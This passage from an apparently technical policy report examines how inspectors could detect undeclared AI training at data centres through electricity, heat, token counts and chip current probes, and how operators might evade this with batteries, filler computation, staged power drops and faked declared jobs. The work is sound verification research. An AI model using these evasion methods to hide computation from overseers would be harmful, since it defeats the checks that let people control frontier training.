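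Scher and Thiergart list simultaneous changes across many chips as a possible but speculative difference between training and inference. They expect power, network traffic and memory use to spike when a run starts, and perhaps to show similar patterns later. They think an operator could probably disguise these changes with little loss of performance, for example by adding servers gradually or using less centralised training.

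The numbers above support that judgement for events the operator can plan. Adding servers steadily over a full day would lose half a day of computing, about 1% of a 47-day run. Failures are more useful to an inspector because the operator doesn't choose when they happen, but they lose much of this advantage if training continues through them.

### Looking for a pattern over several weeks

At Llama 3's failure rate, a month of training includes about 230 unexpected stops. If the system saves a checkpoint every 14 minutes, the month also includes about 3,200 checkpoints. Even if the operator hides most of these events well, an inspector can look for what the rest have in common.

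The inspector could count large, sudden drops in power. Nobody has published how often these happen at honest inference sites, but suppose such a site averages one unexplained drop of at least 10 MW per month. An operator who hides 95% of the 230 stops still leaves about 12. If drops at an honest site occur independently, the chance of 12 or more in a month is less than one in a billion. Hiding 98% would leave about five, and an honest site would have five or more in about 0.4% of months. The operator therefore has to hide nearly every stop to avoid standing out. But faults at honest sites also come in clusters, since one bad switch can cause a dozen drops in a week, so a high count is better used as a reason to ask for an explanation than as proof.

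The inspector could look for checkpoints by lining up the power readings from many intervals and averaging them. Suppose filler work reduces each checkpoint to a dip of 0.5 MW, while the site's load varies randomly by 2 MW from one half-minute to the next. No single dip would stand out, but averaging 3,200 of them would reduce the random variation to about 0.035 MW, one-fourteenth of the dip. This works only if the inspector knows when the checkpoints happen. Each failure probably shifts the schedule, so only about 13 checkpoints would line up before the timing changed. If the operator also randomises the intervals, simple averaging fails.

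The day-long cadence test by Kimpson and colleagues suggests a way to combine such evidence without too many false alarms. But they warn that false alarms at a real site could be correlated over several weeks, which would make them more frequent than the test assumes.

The operator might also interfere with the recordings of permitted work that the inspector uses to set an alarm threshold. Kimpson continuously monitored the current of a single H200 and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 used to set the threshold reduced detection of one type of hidden training to zero. Staging a few sudden power drops while the inspector records normal operation might similarly make later drops look ordinary.

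No published study appears to have measured checkpoints, failures or restarts at the meter of a site that smooths its load. Kimpson and colleagues probed one chip's own power supply and modelled only the fast cadence. A good test would need several months of readings, about one per second, from the grid side of the smoothing equipment, and a log of when the run saved its state or failed. Large operators probably have both already.

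## What does an inspector gain by combining the measurements?

An inspector learns more from two measurements than from one only if something can change one without changing the other. Electricity and heat readings measure the same energy, so the second reading adds almost no information about what the computers are doing. But a battery or a hidden generator changes the electricity reading without changing the heat reading, so an inspector can detect such equipment by comparing the two.

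### Which readings are independent

An inspector who already has one reading should update on the next as follows:

new odds of training = old odds × (chance of the new reading if the site is training ÷ chance of it if the site is honest)

Both chances have to take the earlier readings into account. In the earlier example, a flat load was five times as likely at a training site as at other sites, and it raised the probability of training from 1% to about 5%. If the heat is flat too, the probability stays at 5%, because a site with a flat load and no large store gives off steady heat whether it trains or serves users. The correct factor for the heat reading is therefore 1, and multiplying the odds by five again would wrongly give 20%. The matching heat reading does give the inspector more confidence in the electricity meter.

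Other readings can also share a cause, though less obviously. Offline batch inference can keep a site busy all night and may also make its chips work in lockstep, so it could produce both a flat load and a one-second rhythm. It is less likely to explain sudden stops of the whole site, because batch servers don't usually wait for each other. A rhythm together with such stops is therefore stronger evidence of training than a rhythm together with a flat load.

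Measurements can also share a weakness. A battery large enough to fake a daily rhythm can, with suitable electronics, also flatten the training cadence and fill the dips during checkpoints, so one battery could defeat three tests. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Power and heat measurements all belong to the analog sensor layer, so adding more of them strengthens that layer but doesn't replace the other five.

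### Comparing the timing of heat and electricity

A battery changes when a site draws power from the grid, but the chips still release heat as they work. Suppose the example site trains at a steady 88 MW behind its 92 MWh battery, and the meter reads 100 MW by day and 76 MW at night. The heat leaving the halls stays near 70 MW, whereas it would rise and fall between about 80 and 61 MW if the computers' power use followed the meter readings.

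That missing swing of 19 MW is easy to measure. A constant offset in the thermometers hardly matters, because the inspector compares changes rather than levels. If the offset drifted by 0.1°C between day and night, it would create a false swing of about 1 MW. Weather could also add about 2 MW to the electricity reading by changing how much power the cooling equipment uses, without affecting the halls.

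Thermal lag can't explain the difference. If the water in the cooling loop is replaced every five minutes, a daily rhythm in the heat arrives about five minutes late and at almost full size. Even with a time constant of one hour, the swing shrinks by only 3%. To reduce the swing to a tenth of its size, passive mixing would need a time constant of about 38 hours, or about 330,000 cubic metres of water at the site's flow rate.

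A chilled-water tank can do it with far less water, because the operator controls when the tank fills and empties. The inspector therefore has to measure the heat before it reaches the tank.

| Site | Electricity meter | Heat leaving the halls | Heat leaving the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inference | Daily rhythm | Daily rhythm | Daily rhythm |
| Live inference with a tank | Daily rhythm | Daily rhythm | Can be flat |
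| Steady work behind a battery | Daily rhythm | Flat | Flat |
| Steady work behind a battery, with a tank | Daily rhythm | Flat | Can have a daily rhythm |
| Training slowed at night | Daily rhythm | Daily rhythm | Daily rhythm |

An inspector who measured only outdoors could suspect the honest site in the second row and clear the site in the fourth. An inspector can't catch the operator in the last row with either heat meter, because that operator really does slow the chips at night.

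The mismatch also gives the size of the store:

change in stored energy = ∫ (electricity in − electricity used) dt

At the example site, the heat implies that the battery takes in 92 MWh over half a day, which the inspector can compare with the capacity of the batteries the operator declared. For a declared battery, the inspector could instead put a meter on the battery's own cable. The heat test is more useful for batteries spread through the racks, because such a meter is hard to fit there. Rack batteries holding 33 MWh, the amount estimated from the *EasyRider* prototype, could fake a daily swing of almost 9 MW.

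Heat measurements can also reveal shorter events. If a battery hides a 17-minute failure that cuts the computers' power by 60 MW, the power meter reading stays level, but the heat leaving a cooling loop with a five-minute time constant falls by about 58 MW. The same power cut lowers the heat by 27 MW during a three-minute checkpoint and by 6 MW during a 30-second one. Heat measurements won't reveal these events if the operator runs dummy arithmetic to fill the gap, because that also produces heat.

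The test detects storage and steady work, neither of which proves training. An honest operator might run batch jobs around the clock and use a battery to buy cheaper electricity. The charging hours help distinguish this operator from one using a battery to disguise training as user demand. The disguise requires charging by day and discharging at night, which on many grids means buying power when it is expensive. On a grid with a lot of solar power, though, electricity may be cheapest at midday, so an honest operator would charge then too.

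### Comparing declared output with energy

The operator's records and the meter readings come from different sources, so an inspector can learn more by comparing them than from either alone. An operator that declares inference can report how many tokens its models processed, and the inspector can check whether processing them needed as much energy as the site used.

Energy per token varies widely. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations. The table gives the energy per token for the example site's H100s in 16-bit formats. The values are calculated at a constant 100 MW, which overstates the energy at low utilisation.

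| Utilisation | Energy per token at the meter | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 J | 0.4 trillion |
| 10% | 2.3 J | 4 trillion |
| 40% | 0.56 J | 15 trillion |
| 90% | 0.25 J | 34 trillion |

Published measurements also vary widely, even for one machine. The four-H100 server that Vercellino and colleagues tested in 2026 drew about 2.8 kW while running a model of this size at 25 requests a second, or 112 joules per request. If it could handle 65 requests a second at the same power, each request would take 43 joules. If each request involves 200 tokens, the range is 0.2 to 0.6 joules per token, before cooling and site losses. The chips' clock speed also affects the energy per token.

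If the example site's operator declares that it serves five trillion tokens a day, the site's 2,400 MWh comes to 1.7 joules per token. That is 2.5 to 6.4 times what the measured server would need with the same cooling and losses. Hidden work could account for 60 to 84% of the electricity, but the comparison can't distinguish this from the whole site serving those tokens at 13% utilisation, which wouldn't be surprising for text generation.

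Combining the measurements works better against exaggeration. If the operator declared 50 trillion tokens a day, only 0.17 joules would have been available per token. These chips need 0.23 joules per token at full utilisation, so either the declared count is false, or the model is smaller or uses a number format that needs less energy than the one the operator reported.

With hourly records, the inspector can run a sharper test by plotting the site's power against its tokens per hour and extending the line to zero tokens. If power rises linearly with requests, the honest example site would draw about 18 MW at zero tokens, for its idle servers. If half its servers were used for training around the clock, the figure would be near 59 MW. The token count has to include logged batch jobs. An honest site can also produce a high figure if its servers' power levels off at moderate demand, so a high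 figure is a reason to ask what else is running.

An operator that wants to conceal undeclared work will try to make its declared work look larger. Baker and colleagues say it could declare a job more times than it ran, submit code with calculations that never took place, or declare a model whose outputs it can predict without running the full model. An inspector can look for near-duplicate jobs, check the code for useless calculations, and require the operator to reproduce a model's intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest to catch.

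### Sensors closer to the chip

A sensor on the cable between a power supply and a chip can measure the chip's current before batteries and capacitors smooth it. Smoothing on the chip itself, such as a minimum power draw set by firmware or dummy arithmetic, still changes what the sensor records.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at ten million readings a second. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

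This mark doesn't depend on thousands of chips pausing together, so it can identify training on one chip. Detecting it also doesn't require such a fast instrument. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth involved training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and mixing the updates with a lot of inference. The classifier caught between 48 and 88% of those recordings, and adding a rule for detecting the brief power drop raised this to at least 98%. LoRA restricts what a developer can change in a model, so it is a poor substitute for a large training run from scratch.

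A classifier of this kind has to handle legitimate workloads that weren't in its training data. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, using new recordings from an H200. One wrongly flagged training in every recording of a server processing prompts. The other did so in only 2.4% of those recordings, but it missed all of the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip.

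Kimpson's own method learns only from recordings of the declared work, here generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle, and flags anything that looks different. This monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training. Its alarm was also on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an alarm indicates undeclared work but not whether that work is training.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them entirely, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of honest idling, which an inspector would notice at once. But when idle time was used to set the alarm threshold and not to fit the model, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. An inspector can detect this failure by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. Even this check can mislead,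 because ordinary training may trigger an alarm when better-disguised training doesn't.

One day of recordings isn't enough either. In a small side test, a reference built from a single day's recordings flagged 29% of the same declared work when it ran on other days. The main test used only one model, which had 168 million parameters and was tiny by commercial standards.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors to read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They did this in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it also worked on types of GPU it hadn't learned from. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier. The hardest disguises, which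 they designed knowing how an earlier classifier worked, still reduced detection to between 43% and 87%.

This study included machines with up to eight GPUs, while the probe studies each used only one. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, partly because traffic between the chips also left traces. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, though those use tens of thousands of chips, far more than this study tested.

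The main drawback of relying on the counters is that the operator's own software reads them and could report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need counters the operator can't alter, signed data and protected monitoring software. The inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access to the servers. Neither probe study used a chip with the GB200's smoothing firmware, so neither shows how well the method works when the chip holds its own power steady.

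### False alarms across many chips and sites

A low false-alarm rate on one chip can produce many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of recordings that contained no training. At that rate, it would flag about 1,900 of the example site's 62,700 chips at any moment if none were training. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would mean about 7,100 an hour across the site. That rate is uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of declared inference. The data are consistent with up to about six false alarms an hour per chip during inference.

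A large hidden run occupies thousands of chips, so the inspector can look for it by counting alarms across a sample instead of investigating chips one by one. Suppose the inspector fits probes to 100 chips chosen at random, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm. Eight or more alarms would occur at once only about 1% of the time at a site with no hidden training, but more than 90% of the time if a tenth of the site's chips were secretly training. These figures assume that alarms on different chips are independent, which would not hold if a software update changed the current of every chip on the same day. The inspector would also have to move the probes without notice, so that the operator couldn't steer hidden work away from them.

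Similar arithmetic applies across sites. Suppose 1,000 sites say they are running inference, but 10 of them are secretly training. A monthly test catches 80% of those 10 but flags 1% of the honest sites. The inspector can add a second, equally good test and investigate when either test flags a site, or only when both do.

| Rule for opening an inquiry | Honest sites flagged | Training sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are training |
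|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 8 | 45% |
| Either of two independent tests | 20 | 9.6 | 33% |
| Both of two independent tests | 0.1 | 6.4 | 98% |
| Both of two tests that measure the same thing | 10 | 8 | 45% |

Requiring both alarms makes false accusations rare, but an operator then needs to defeat only one test. Accepting either alarm makes evasion harder but doubles the number of honest sites that the inspector has to investigate. The better rule depends on what follows an alarm. Sending 20 unnecessary letters a month to ask for records is tolerable, but ordering 20 unnecessary shutdowns wouldn't be.

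False alarms also accumulate. A single test run monthly would flag honest sites about 120 times a year, and many of those flags would probably be for the same sites and the same reason. The day-long cadence test by Kimpson and colleagues would wrongly flag only about one of the 1,000 sites, however long the inspector watched, provided its false alarms don't cluster.

### From an alarm to an answer

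Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Baker and colleagues set out steps for ambiguous findings that grow more intrusive as they go. Applied to the example site, they might run like this:

1. **Ask.** The meter shows a daily rhythm and the halls' heat is flat. The inspector asks about batteries and requests hourly logs of tokens, jobs and maintenance. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions, as in arms control.
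2. **Re-run a sample.** The inspector picks declared jobs at random and repeats parts of them on a secure cluster, to check that they produce the declared results.
3. **Look closer.** If doubts remain, the inspector tests more samples, interviews more staff and moves current probes onto randomly chosen chips. The IAEA takes a similar step when it repeats a nuclear facility's physical inventory, which is slow and costly.
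4. **Inspect directly.** People examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees who already have access. As a last resort, the inspector reads the code, which gives up confidentiality.
5. **Pause.** In an extreme case, the operator switches off some or all of the chips during the investigation. At the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, pausing the whole example site for a week would cost about $21 million.

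Re-running inference takes preparation, because the same prompt can give different answers. The operator has to record the random numbers the software used and which requests it processed together, and rounding differences can still change the result. Baker and colleagues suggest using integer arithmetic to remove most of these differences. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work was real. To put an upper limit on hidden work using the energy that the declared work doesn't account for, the inspector also has to know the chips' clock speed, as Kimpson and colleagues found.

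The operator must also still have the data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference, but they suggest keeping them for perhaps only a few days, to protect users. By the time a month of energy readings gave the inspector a reason to check, the operator would have deleted most of the evidence. The inspector could avoid this by choosing a small random sample every day for longer storage, before suspecting anything.

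An early alarm also gives the inspector more time to act before the run ends. At 40% utilisation, the example site can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 47 days. An alarm from the cadence on the first day leaves more than six weeks to ask questions, re-run jobs and arrange a visit. If the inspector first collects a month of hourly readings, only about two weeks remain, and a few slow replies from the operator could use them up.
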